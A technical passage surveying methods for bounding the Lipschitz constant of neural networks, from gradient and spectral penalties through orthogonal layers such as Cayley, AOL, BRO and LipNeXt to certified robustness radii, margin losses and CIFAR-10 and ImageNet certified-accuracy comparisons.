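Gradient penalties became popular through generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network, called the critic, estimates a distance between the real and the generated images. Brau and colleagues explain that this distance is the largest gap any 1-Lipschitz critic can produce between its average output on real images and its average output on generated ones. Without the Lipschitz condition,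 the gap would have no maximum, because multiplying the critic's output by ten would make the gap ten times larger.

The first Wasserstein GANs clipped every weight to a small interval. In 2017, Gulrajani and co-workers replaced the clipping with the penalty λ(‖∇F(x)‖ − 1)², evaluated at random points between real and generated images. The penalty pulls the gradient's length towards 1 from both sides, since the best critic is as steep as the Lipschitz condition allows. Suppose all real data lie at x = 3, all generated data lie at x = 0, and the critic is F(x) = ax. Training then maximises 3a − λ(a − 1)², which gives a = 1 + 3/(2λ). With λ = 10, the slope is 1.15, which is close enough to 1 for training a generator, but the penalty does not guarantee a slope of at most 1.

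A gradient penalty suits cases where the network's behaviour near the data matters and no proven bound on the Lipschitz constant is needed. It also works with any differentiable architecture, including standard attention, which has no finite global constant.

### Penalising the weights

A penalty on the weights affects all inputs. In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato proposed adding (λ/2)σ² to the loss for each layer, where σ is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix W. The derivative of this term is λσuvᵀ, where v is the input direction that W stretches most and u is the direction W maps it to. A gradient step on the penalty therefore shrinks only the largest singular value, whereas weight decay shrinks all of them. Starting from diag(2, 1), a step of size 0.1 gives diag(1.8, 1) with the spectral penalty and diag(1.8, 0.9) with weight decay.

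The penalty adds about one round of power iteration per layer at each training step. One round is usually enough because the weights change little between steps, so the previous u and v are a good starting point. The final spectral norms depend on how strongly the rest of the loss pushes them up, so the constant can't be known in advance. Once training ends, their product is a proven bound on the constant, and the penalty will have made that bound smaller.

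LiResNet, an image classifier from 2023, is trained with a direct penalty on the product of its blocks' Lipschitz constants. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report that the computation occasionally overflowed when they trained LiResNet on ImageNet with 16-bit numbers, so they had to use slower 32-bit arithmetic.

Parseval networks use a stricter penalty, which pushes every singular value towards 1:

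R(W) = (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖².

The norm is again the Frobenius norm. R is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, and a square matrix with this property is called orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves all Euclidean lengths, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The gradient of R is 2βW(WᵀW − I), and a gradient step with learning rate α = ½ and β = ½ is

W ← W + ½W(I − WᵀW).

As Brau and colleagues point out, this is the first-order version of Björck and Bowie's 1971 algorithm for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to W. The step keeps the singular directions of W and replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999 over four steps. Near 1, an error of e becomes about 1.5e², so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. A singular value above √5, or about 2.24, grows, so it is safest to scale W to a spectral norm of at most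 1 before starting.

During training, the classification loss keeps pushing the weights away from orthogonality, and each update leaves time for only a few corrections. Suppose the loss raises a singular value s by 0.001 at each step, and the penalty step is the weaker W ← W + 0.01·W(I − WᵀW). The two effects balance when s(s² − 1) = 0.1, which gives s ≈ 1.047. The excess over 1 is small for one layer, but the product bound for 50 such layers is about 10.

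The penalty also requires products of full matrices. For an n × n layer, each product takes about n³ operations, compared with Bn² for passing a batch of B examples through the layer. With n = 1,024 and B = 256, each product takes four times as many operations as the forward pass. Researchers have extended the penalty to convolutions, but Brau and colleagues note that this loses the convergence guarantee. Weight penalties are most useful for improving generalisation or keeping training stable, where a constant somewhat above the target does no harm.

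### Rescaling after each step

Gouk, Frank, Pfahringer and Cree turned the penalty into a hard limit. After each ordinary optimiser step, their method computes the operator norm of each weight matrix and rescales the matrix if the norm exceeds a chosen limit c:

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

The method leaves a weight matrix W unchanged if its norm ‖W‖ is at most c. With k layers and 1-Lipschitz activations, the network's Lipschitz constant is then at most cᵏ, provided the norms are exact. The method works for several distances, including the one given by the maximum norm, for which ‖W‖ takes almost no time to compute. For Euclidean distance, the method uses power iteration, which slightly underestimates ‖W‖, so the true norm can end up slightly above c.

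Gouk and co-workers reported in 2021 that networks trained this way did better on unseen data than those trained with other common regularisers, most noticeably when training data were scarce. They aimed to improve generalisation, and the best c for that may be well above 1.

Rescaling also shrinks singular values that are already within the bound c. With c = 1, it turns diag(2, 1) into diag(1, 0.5), whereas clipping the singular values to at most 1 would give diag(1, 1). Clipping leaves the smaller values unchanged but requires a full singular value decomposition, which is much slower than power iteration. Rescaling is a reasonable choice for an existing architecture because it changes neither the layers nor the loss.

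### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and co-workers introduced in 2018 for GAN critics, puts the division inside the network. The optimiser trains a free matrix θ, but the layer multiplies its input by W = θ/‖θ‖. Unlike Gouk and co-workers' rescaling, this also enlarges matrices whose norm is below 1, and the gradient takes the division into account. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the gradient with respect to θ is

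(G − ⟨G, W⟩uvᵀ)/‖θ‖,

where ⟨G, W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This gradient is perpendicular to θ, so no effort goes into changing the overall size of θ, which has no effect on the output. As with the spectral norm penalty, the extra cost is about one round of power iteration per step. At test time, W is a stored matrix like any other.

For convolutions, the guarantee depends on which norm the software uses. PyTorch's built-in function divides by the norm of the flattened filter, which can be smaller than the norm of the convolution. For the averaging filter from the previous section, the filter norm is 1/3, so the division triples the weights and the normalised convolution has a constant of 3. To get a constant of 1, the power iteration must run on the convolution itself.

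Even with the correct norm, only the largest singular value has to equal 1. For example, the layers diag(1, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1) each have a spectral norm of 1, but together they halve every input. The network's Lipschitz constant is then 0.5 when the limit allows 1, so the network is flatter than it needs to be. This shrinkage can compound with depth. Twenty copies of diag(1, 0.5) in a row reduce the second coordinate to about a millionth of its size. Orthogonal matrices prevent this because all their singular values are 1 and their products are also orthogonal.

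### Two layers with a built-in limit

A network can guarantee orthogonality by computing its weight matrix from free parameters with a formula that only produces orthogonal matrices. The optimiser then works on the parameters without any constraint. The Cayley transform is one such formula. From any square matrix θ, form A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then set

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

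The inverse always exists. If (I + A)x were zero for some x, then xᵀx + xᵀAx would be zero too. But xᵀAx is always zero for a skew-symmetric A, because it equals its own negative, so xᵀx = 0 and x = 0. To see that W is orthogonal, use (I + A)ᵀ = I − A and (I − A)ᵀ = I + A:

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute, since both contain only I and A. After swapping them, everything cancels and WᵀW = I.

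For two inputs, A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and W is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). With a = ½, W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). As a grows, the angle approaches 180 degrees but never reaches it. Luo and colleagues state that, in general, the Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. This excludes all reflections, but flipping the sign of one fixed coordinate makes such matrices reachable.

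The Cayley transform requires a matrix inverse, which takes about n³ operations for an n × n layer. The network must compute this inverse and differentiate through it at every training step. For convolutions, Trockman and Kolter, who introduced the Cayley layer in 2021, use a Fourier transform to get one small matrix per frequency and apply the Cayley transform to each. Converting the result back would produce a filter as large as the image, so the layer also works with frequencies at test time and needs a Fourier transform and its inverse for every input.

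Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid both the inverse and the Fourier transform. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of a free matrix θ:

W = θD^(−1/2), with Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|.

D is a diagonal matrix, so D^(−1/2) only requires n square roots. To prove the limit, take any x and let y = D^(−1/2)x. Then

‖Wx‖² = yᵀθᵀθy = Σᵢⱼ (θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ yᵢyⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ| (yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2.

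The inequality holds because |yᵢyⱼ| ≤ (yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2. Since θᵀθ is symmetric, the last sum equals Σᵢ Dᵢᵢyᵢ² = yᵀDy, which is ‖x‖². Therefore ‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖x‖ for every x.

For θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the matrix θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so D = diag(2, 3). The singular values of W are 1 and 0.41, compared with 1 and 0.38 after spectral normalisation. W is exactly orthogonal when θ is square and its columns are perpendicular, because D then contains only their squared lengths. Prach and Lampert found that training brings the weights close to this state, which explains the name.

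The exponent on D must be −1/2 for the limit to hold. Hu and colleagues print the formula with D⁻¹, which gives W = 2 for a single weight θ = 0.5 and so exceeds the limit.

For convolutions, AOL applies the same formula to the filter convolved with itself and obtains one scaling factor per input channel. A 3 × 3 filter stays 3 × 3, and after training the layer is an ordinary convolution. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, AOL did about as well as most methods of the time on certified robust accuracy. It is a good first choice when simplicity and fast predictions matter more than exact orthogonality.

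### Other constructions and how they compare

The table lists four further constructions next to these two. The matrix D is the one from AOL, and b is a learned offset.

| Layer | Output for input x | Convolutions | Weight stored for test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹x + b, with A = θ − θᵀ | one matrix per frequency | yes, in frequency form |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2)x + b | ordinary small filter | yes |
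| SOC | exp(θ − θᵀ)x + b | several convolutions in a row for each input | only for dense layers |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | ordinary small filters | yes |
| Sandwich | √2·Aᵀ ReLU(√2·Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I | one matrix per frequency | yes, in frequency form |
| BRO | (I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ)x + b | one matrix per frequency | yes, in frequency form |

SOC uses the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is orthogonal for every skew-symmetric A. For convolutions, the layer keeps only the first few terms of the series and applies the powers of A by convolving the input repeatedly. The layer therefore has no single filter to store, and using more terms makes the approximation more accurate but predictions slower.

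*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) introduces SLL, a residual layer whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, compared with the bound of 1 + Lip(g) for ordinary residual blocks. Its Jacobian is I − 2θD⁻¹Sθᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S contains the ReLU slopes. By the AOL proof, θD⁻¹Sθᵀ has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. With one input and θ = 1, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. The bound of 1 is exact here, whereas the product bound for the absolute value was 2.

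Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer also includes the activation, and computes A and B with an extended Cayley transform. Brau and colleagues give a simplified formula that omits the two factors of √2. That version is still 1-Lipschitz, but its constant can't exceed ½.

BRO reflects the input by reversing its component in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaving the perpendicular component unchanged. The matrix θ must have fewer columns than rows, since a square invertible θ always gives −I and leaves nothing to learn. BRO inverts a matrix only as wide as θ, which is smaller than the one inverted in the Cayley transform. If θ is nonzero, the BRO matrix has an eigenvalue of −1, which a Cayley matrix never has, so the two formulas cannot produce the same matrix.

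The choice among these layers seems to affect accuracy only slightly. Hu and colleagues quote a comparison by Lai and co-workers, who introduced BRO in 2025. It covers six constructions (Cayley, SOC, SLL, BRO and two others that produce orthogonal matrices) and a LiResNet-style penalty, all trained on the image set CIFAR-10 with extra generated images. Test accuracy ranged from 85.4 to 87.2 per cent, with BRO highest, and certified accuracy varied by about as much. The penalty reached 86.7 per cent, the same as Cayley. The models had between 59 and 83 million parameters, so part of the spread may reflect model size.

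Prach, Brau and co-workers published a systematic comparison of memory use, speed and certified accuracy in 2024. According to Brau and colleagues, it found that the residual term in layers such as SLL improves performance, but SLL is near the bottom in Lai and co-workers' figures, at 85.6 per cent. The 2024 comparison predates BRO and LipNeXt, so it is partly out of date as a guide to the fastest or most accurate layer. Brau and colleagues do not rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and the size of disturbance to certify.

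AOL and SLL suit convolutional networks that must make predictions quickly, because they need no Fourier transforms. Cayley and BRO require those transforms but provide exact orthogonality, so they are better choices when orthogonality matters more than speed. SOC is hard to justify when prediction time is limited.

### Keeping the optimiser on orthogonal matrices

All these layers evaluate their formula at every training step. One can avoid this by starting with an orthogonal W and only ever making updates that keep it orthogonal. Subtracting the gradient G, as ordinary gradient descent does, would break orthogonality. Instead, form the skew-symmetric matrix K = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW) and set

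W ← W·exp(−αK),

where α is the learning rate. K is the part of the gradient that rotates W, and the discarded part would stretch it. Since exp(−αK) is orthogonal, so is the new W.

For example, let W = I and α = 1, and let G have rows (0.3, 0.2) and (0, −0.1). Then K has rows (0, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0), and the update rotates W by 0.1 radians. Ordinary gradient descent would give a matrix with rows (0.7, −0.2) and (0, 1.1), whose spectral norm is above 1.1.

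Computing a full matrix exponential at each step would be slow. For LipNeXt, the largest 1-Lipschitz image classifier so far, Hu and colleagues usually compute only the first few terms of the series. These suffice because big networks train with learning rates of around 0.001, which keeps αK small. They stop at the squared term if the Frobenius norm of the exponent is below 0.05, at the cubed term if it is below 0.25 and at the fourth power if it is below 1. They compute the full exponential only for larger exponents. The orthogonality constraint then adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. SOC cannot use this shortcut to the same extent because it exponentiates the whole parameter matrix instead of a small change.

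Cutting the series off makes W slightly non-orthogonal. If the exponent rotates a plane by an angle t, the series up to the squared term also stretches that plane by a factor of √(1 + t⁴/4). Below the 0.05 threshold, this factor exceeds 1 by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so 10,000 steps would raise the layer's constant by no more than 0.2 per cent. The longer series shrink the plane slightly. Hu and colleagues remove the accumulated error once per epoch by computing the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and replacing W with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. Between these corrections, the network is only approximately 1-Lipschitz, even without rounding errors.

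They also adapt Lookahead, a method that steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with earlier ones. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so their version adds up the exponents from several steps, returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the sum.

LipNeXt's optimiser is a version of Adam, which divides each entry of an averaged gradient by a measure of that entry's recent size. Applying Adam to K keeps the result skew-symmetric, because entries (i, j) and (j, i) of K have equal squares and so get the same divisor. The published pseudocode instead applies Adam to the projected gradient WK, which is not skew-symmetric in general. Implementations based on the paper can avoid this problem by using K.

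### LipNeXt's architecture

The update rule works for matrices but not for convolution filters. Brau and colleagues know of no comparable rule that acts directly on a filter and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz, so LipNeXt uses no learned convolutions. It shifts some channels by one pixel and learns only the orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the borders preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. For example, a filter with two neighbouring weights a and b multiplies a uniform row of pixels by a + b, and a row that alternates between 1 and −1 by a − b or its negative. To preserve distances, both factors must have size 1, so (a + b)² = (a − b)²,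 which means that a or b must be 0. The theorem holds only if the filter is small compared with the image, a condition missing from its statement. On a row of three pixels, a filter with weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserves all distances.

A LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here X holds the channel values at every pixel, and p is a learned pattern that marks each position. R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels. S divides the channels into five groups, shifts four of them by one pixel, each in a different direction, and leaves the fifth in place. Each shifted group contains 1/8 or 1/16 of the channels. Because R mixes the channels, the shifts do not always affect the same ones. Over successive blocks, information spreads across the image as it would in a stack of 3 × 3 convolutions.

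The activation σ takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Like the matrices and the shifts, it has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Adding p or b does not change distances. Finally, the network replaces each channel with the Euclidean length of its values over all pixels, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass over ImageNet. BRONet, a network built from BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters, and LiResNet took 5.3 minutes with 51 million. Part of the difference comes from number formats rather than the orthogonality method, because LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, LiResNet needs 32-bit numbers, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers. Still, the comparison shows that orthogonal weights no longer prevent training a network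 with a billion parameters.

Hu and colleagues also tested how to divide a billion parameters between depth and width, using 400 ImageNet classes. A network of 32 layers did best, with an ordinary accuracy of 51.7 per cent, against 49.5 per cent for 8 layers and 50.1 per cent for 128. LipNeXt is currently the strongest starting point for a new large image model that needs a built-in limit. It is less useful for an existing convolutional network because it would replace every layer.

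### Training against a semidefinite bound

All the methods that limit weights control each layer separately and rely on the product bound. Training against LipSDP instead would restrict individual layers less, since only the network as a whole has to stay below the limit. However, the LipSDP matrix contains products of the weights W and the multipliers T. Finding T is a convex problem when W is fixed, but finding both during training is not. The method of Pauli et al. (2021) therefore keeps T fixed while it updates the weights.

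ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, remove part of the obstacle by changing variables. They replace T by its inverse, and the weights by transformed weights multiplied by that inverse, which makes the LipSDP condition convex in all the new variables. Their method, Lip-Loop, alternates between ordinary gradient descent on the network and a semidefinite program that lowers the bound, while a further term pulls the two sets of variables together. The training loss and the link between the variables remain non-convex, so there is no guarantee that the process converges.

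On MNIST, Lip-Loop produced a network with a bound of 9.8 and a test accuracy of 97.1 per cent, compared with 140.6 and 96.5 per cent for ordinary training and 13.2 and 96.3 per cent for Pauli and co-workers' method. On an artificial task with two inputs, the bound fell from 339.1 to 35.2, but accuracy also fell, from 96.0 to 91.2 per cent. The semidefinite program's running time grows with the cube of the number of hidden units, so Lip-Loop suits small networks, such as controllers, where a tight bound justifies slow training.

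For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a second method, RS-LMI. It gives each layer a number τ and requires that WᵀW not exceed τ in any direction, so the layer's spectral norm is at most √τ. They present a theorem that LipSDP splits exactly into these per-layer conditions, which would make the product of the √τ values as tight as the LipSDP bound. The theorem is wrong in general, because in the two-unit example from the previous section the product of the spectral norms is 6.32, but LipSDP gives 3.61. RS-LMI therefore uses the product bound in training, which can be looser than the LipSDP bound.

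To save time, RS-LMI checks each condition only on a random subspace with far fewer dimensions than the layer, and penalises violations. This can miss the direction in which the layer stretches its input most. For example, if a layer with 100 inputs multiplies one coordinate by 10 and leaves the others unchanged, the largest stretch in a random 10-dimensional subspace is typically only about 3.3. Although ul Abdeen and colleagues claim that the limit holds with high probability, the subspace stays fixed during training, so the optimiser can avoid the penalty while W grows in directions outside it. The resulting values are best treated as estimates until someone computes the spectral norms of the trained layers.

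With that reservation, the savings are large. The comparison includes GloRo, which trains with the product bound, and LipDiff, which turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem.

| Task and method | Accuracy (%) | Reported constant | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 77 | 35.45 | 5,520 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, LipDiff | 80 | 14.82 | 2,777 | 60.05 |
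| CIFAR-10, RS-LMI | 83.1 | 13.58 | 1,102 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, GloRo | 35.5 | 195,633 | 2,157 | 5.28 |
| ImageNet, LipDiff | 66 | 52,546 | 29,648 | 116.8 |
| ImageNet, RS-LMI | 63 | 65,464 | 1,533 | 5.41 |

ul Abdeen and colleagues describe RS-LMI's bounds as the tightest, but this is true only on CIFAR-10. LipDiff has a lower value on ImageNet, and also on MNIST, at 14.76 compared with 15.09. None of the ImageNet values is small enough to be useful. With a constant of 65,464, an input change of length 0.001 could still move the output by 65.

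For networks with one hidden layer, one method of training against LipSDP is guaranteed never to increase its objective. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, start from a trained ReLU network with one output. They record which hidden units are active on which training examples and require this pattern to stay the same. They also fix the output weights and the multipliers T. The network's outputs on the training data and the LipSDP condition are then both linear in the remaining weights, so minimising the squared error plus a multiple of the squared Lipschitz bound is a convex problem, and a standard solver finds its global minimum. The method then recomputes T for the new weights and repeats. Neither step can raise the objective, because the previous solution is still allowed.

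The result is the best network only for the given activation pattern and output weights. Yin and Lesage-Landry tested the method on five regression tasks with 100 hidden units, starting from networks trained with Pauli and co-workers' method. It lowered the objective by an average of 3.7 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the task. The objective combines the error and the squared bound, so these figures do not measure the fall in the Lipschitz constant alone.

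The activation pattern was essential. When Yin and Lesage-Landry used a random half of the 100 units' patterns, the guarantee no longer applied, and on every task the average objective ended between 4 and 109 per cent worse than it started. They also attacked the finished networks with small input changes, using three kinds of starting network for each task. In 8 of the 15 combinations of task and starting network, the convex method alone had the lowest median error at every attack strength, including zero.

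## From a small constant to a guaranteed prediction

A limit on the Lipschitz constant guarantees a classifier's prediction only if the margin is large enough. Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, y the predicted class and M the margin. An input change δ changes the scores by a vector a, whose Euclidean length is at most L‖δ‖. For another class j to overtake y, its score must gain at least M on the score of y:

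M ≤ aⱼ − a_y ≤ √2·‖a‖ ≤ √2·L‖δ‖.

The second inequality holds because aⱼ − a_y is the product of a with a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1, and this vector has length √2. No change shorter than

r = M/(√2·L)

can therefore alter the predicted class, so r is a certified radius. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 1, it is 1.06. The √2 appears because the shortest score change that closes the gap lowers the top score by 0.75 and raises the second by 0.75, which has length 1.06.

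If all scores grow tenfold, the margin becomes 15 and the constant becomes 10, so the radius is still 1.06. A large margin alone is therefore no better a sign of stability than a small constant. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary ResNet-56 with a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34 on the same image, yet its prediction is certified up to a distance of 0.24.

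When inputs and scores are both measured in the p-norm, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p). *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives this general form. The factor is 2 for the maximum norm and 1 for the sum of absolute changes, so with L = 1, a margin of 1.5 gives a radius of 0.75 for the maximum norm and 1.5 for the sum. L must be the Lipschitz constant for the norm being used.

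Using the last layer's weights often gives a larger certified radius. Suppose the layer computes score j as wⱼ·h(x) + bⱼ, where h is 1-Lipschitz. The difference between scores y and j then has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w_y − wⱼ‖, and the certified radius is the smallest value of (F_y − Fⱼ)/‖w_y − wⱼ‖ over all other classes j. Perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 give the factor √2 again, while vectors that lie closer together give a larger radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a certificate of this kind for BRONet.

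The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. It can be well below that distance because, as Massena and colleagues point out, the proof allows for every score change of length L‖δ‖, including changes that no input could cause. A certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, so certified robust accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly.

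The same reasoning covers networks that make many predictions per input. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and an attacker must spread one disturbance over all of them. If pixel i has certified radius rᵢ, flipping a set of pixels requires a disturbance of length ε, where ε² is at least the sum of their rᵢ². For three pixels with radii 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, a disturbance of length 0.5 can flip at most two, since the squared radii sum to 0.43 and 0.5² is only 0.25. Treating each pixel separately would allow all three to flip. Sorting the pixels by radius quickly gives the worst-case number of flipped pixels for a whole image.

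### Losses that enlarge the margin

Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images whose correct class leads by more than √2·L·ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the most common radius in this field, the lead must exceed about 0.2. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, does not specify a required lead. An ordinary network can lower this loss by enlarging all its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do so freely. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their certified radii can add up to at most d. The choice of loss affects how this limited margin is distributed among the training images.

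The hinge loss is max(0, √2·L·ε − M), where M is now the lead of the correct class, which is negative if the prediction is wrong. If the target √2·L·ε is 0.2, a lead of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.15. Once the lead reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and training stops trying to increase the lead for that image.

A smoother version subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting cross-entropy by t. For two classes this gives

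t·log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss max(0, m − M). A higher temperature rounds off the hinge's corner, so images with large margins continue to influence training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) sets both m and t to ¼, which gives an image with a margin of 1 only 5 per cent of the maximum influence on the weights. Raising t to 1 increases this to 32 per cent. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images).

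GloRo instead adds an "abstain" class, whose score is the second-highest score plus √2·L·ε. The network certifies an image at radius ε exactly when the abstain class does not win. For example, if the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.7 and L = 1, the abstain class scores 1.9 at ε = 36/255, so the image is certified. At twice that radius it scores 2.1 and wins. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the abstain class. Since L appears in the abstain score, minimising the loss also tends to reduce the network's Lipschitz bound. EMMA, the loss behind LiResNet and LipNeXt, sets a separate offset for each competing class and so concentrates on the classes that are close.

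Lai and colleagues use a loss that reduces the influence of images with large margins. Their logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after applying an offset ξ and a temperature T. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. For two classes, the pull on the margin is then 1.30 at a margin of zero and 0.07 at a margin of 2. Without the factor (1 − p)^β, it would be 0.94 and 0.50. An earlier method, certificate regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the margin from the loss and so rewards extra margin equally however large it already is.

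To justify the new loss, Lai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training loss that rises as the network's capacity falls. With their own bound on capacity, this limit is uninformative for images. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the capacity bound is the average length of the inputs divided by the target margin. This ratio is well above 1 for CIFAR-10, which makes the lower limit negative, and the loss is already known to lie between 0 and 1.

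The experimental evidence is better. For a small network on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy from 62.1 to 63.4 per cent at radius 36/255 and from 29.2 to 32.6 per cent at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5 to 76.9 per cent. On ImageNet, adding the loss to a LiResNet raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3 to 36.6 per cent and clean accuracy from 47.3 to 47.8 per cent. It is unclear how much of the gain on small networks comes from the annealing factor, since the new loss also includes an offset and a temperature. On CIFAR-100, changing β from 1 to 7 moved certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than 0.3 points.

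### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The usual radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of length 36/255 could alter one value by 36 levels out of 255, or every value by about 0.65 levels. The table compares AOL, BRONet and LipNeXt using figures from Lai et al. and Hu et al. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

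| Data set and network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
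| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2,000 | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not listed |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on both data sets, but the size of its lead on ImageNet depends on which version of BRONet it is compared with. Hu and colleagues report a 3 per cent gain over earlier work, which is correct for BRONet without generated images. BRONet with generated images is only half a point behind LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. At radius 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 14.2 per cent for a much smaller LiResNet. This LipNeXt result comes from a separate network trained for the larger radius, with a clean accuracy of 41.0 per cent.

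Uncertified defences do considerably better. The best known is adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify inputs that an attack has altered. The highest robust accuracy that Brau and colleagues cite for such defences on CIFAR-10 is 74 per cent, from Bartoldson and co-workers, who trained on 300 million generated images. Their attacks may change every pixel value by up to 8/255, so the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Under attacks of that size, BRONet's accuracy is 21.0 per cent. For attacks limited by Euclidean distance, Wang and co-workers reported about 85 per cent accuracy at radius 128/255 in 2023, compared with LipNeXt's certified 55.8 per cent at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255.

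Part of this gap may come from the certificate rather than the network. Lai and colleagues attacked a 37-million-parameter BRONet with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 69.9, 55.3 and 40.4 per cent at the three radii, while its accuracy under attack was 76.1, 69.7 and 62.6 per cent. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because the certificate can fail to certify robust inputs and the attack can miss adversarial examples. At 108/255 the two figures differ by 22 points, and a tighter certificate might recover some of them without retraining.

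A Euclidean certificate is also a poor substitute for one in the maximum norm. A change of up to 2/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of 0.43, just over 108/255. The larger BRONet's Euclidean certificates therefore certify at most 42.5 per cent of test images against such changes, whereas methods designed for the maximum norm certify almost 63 per cent.

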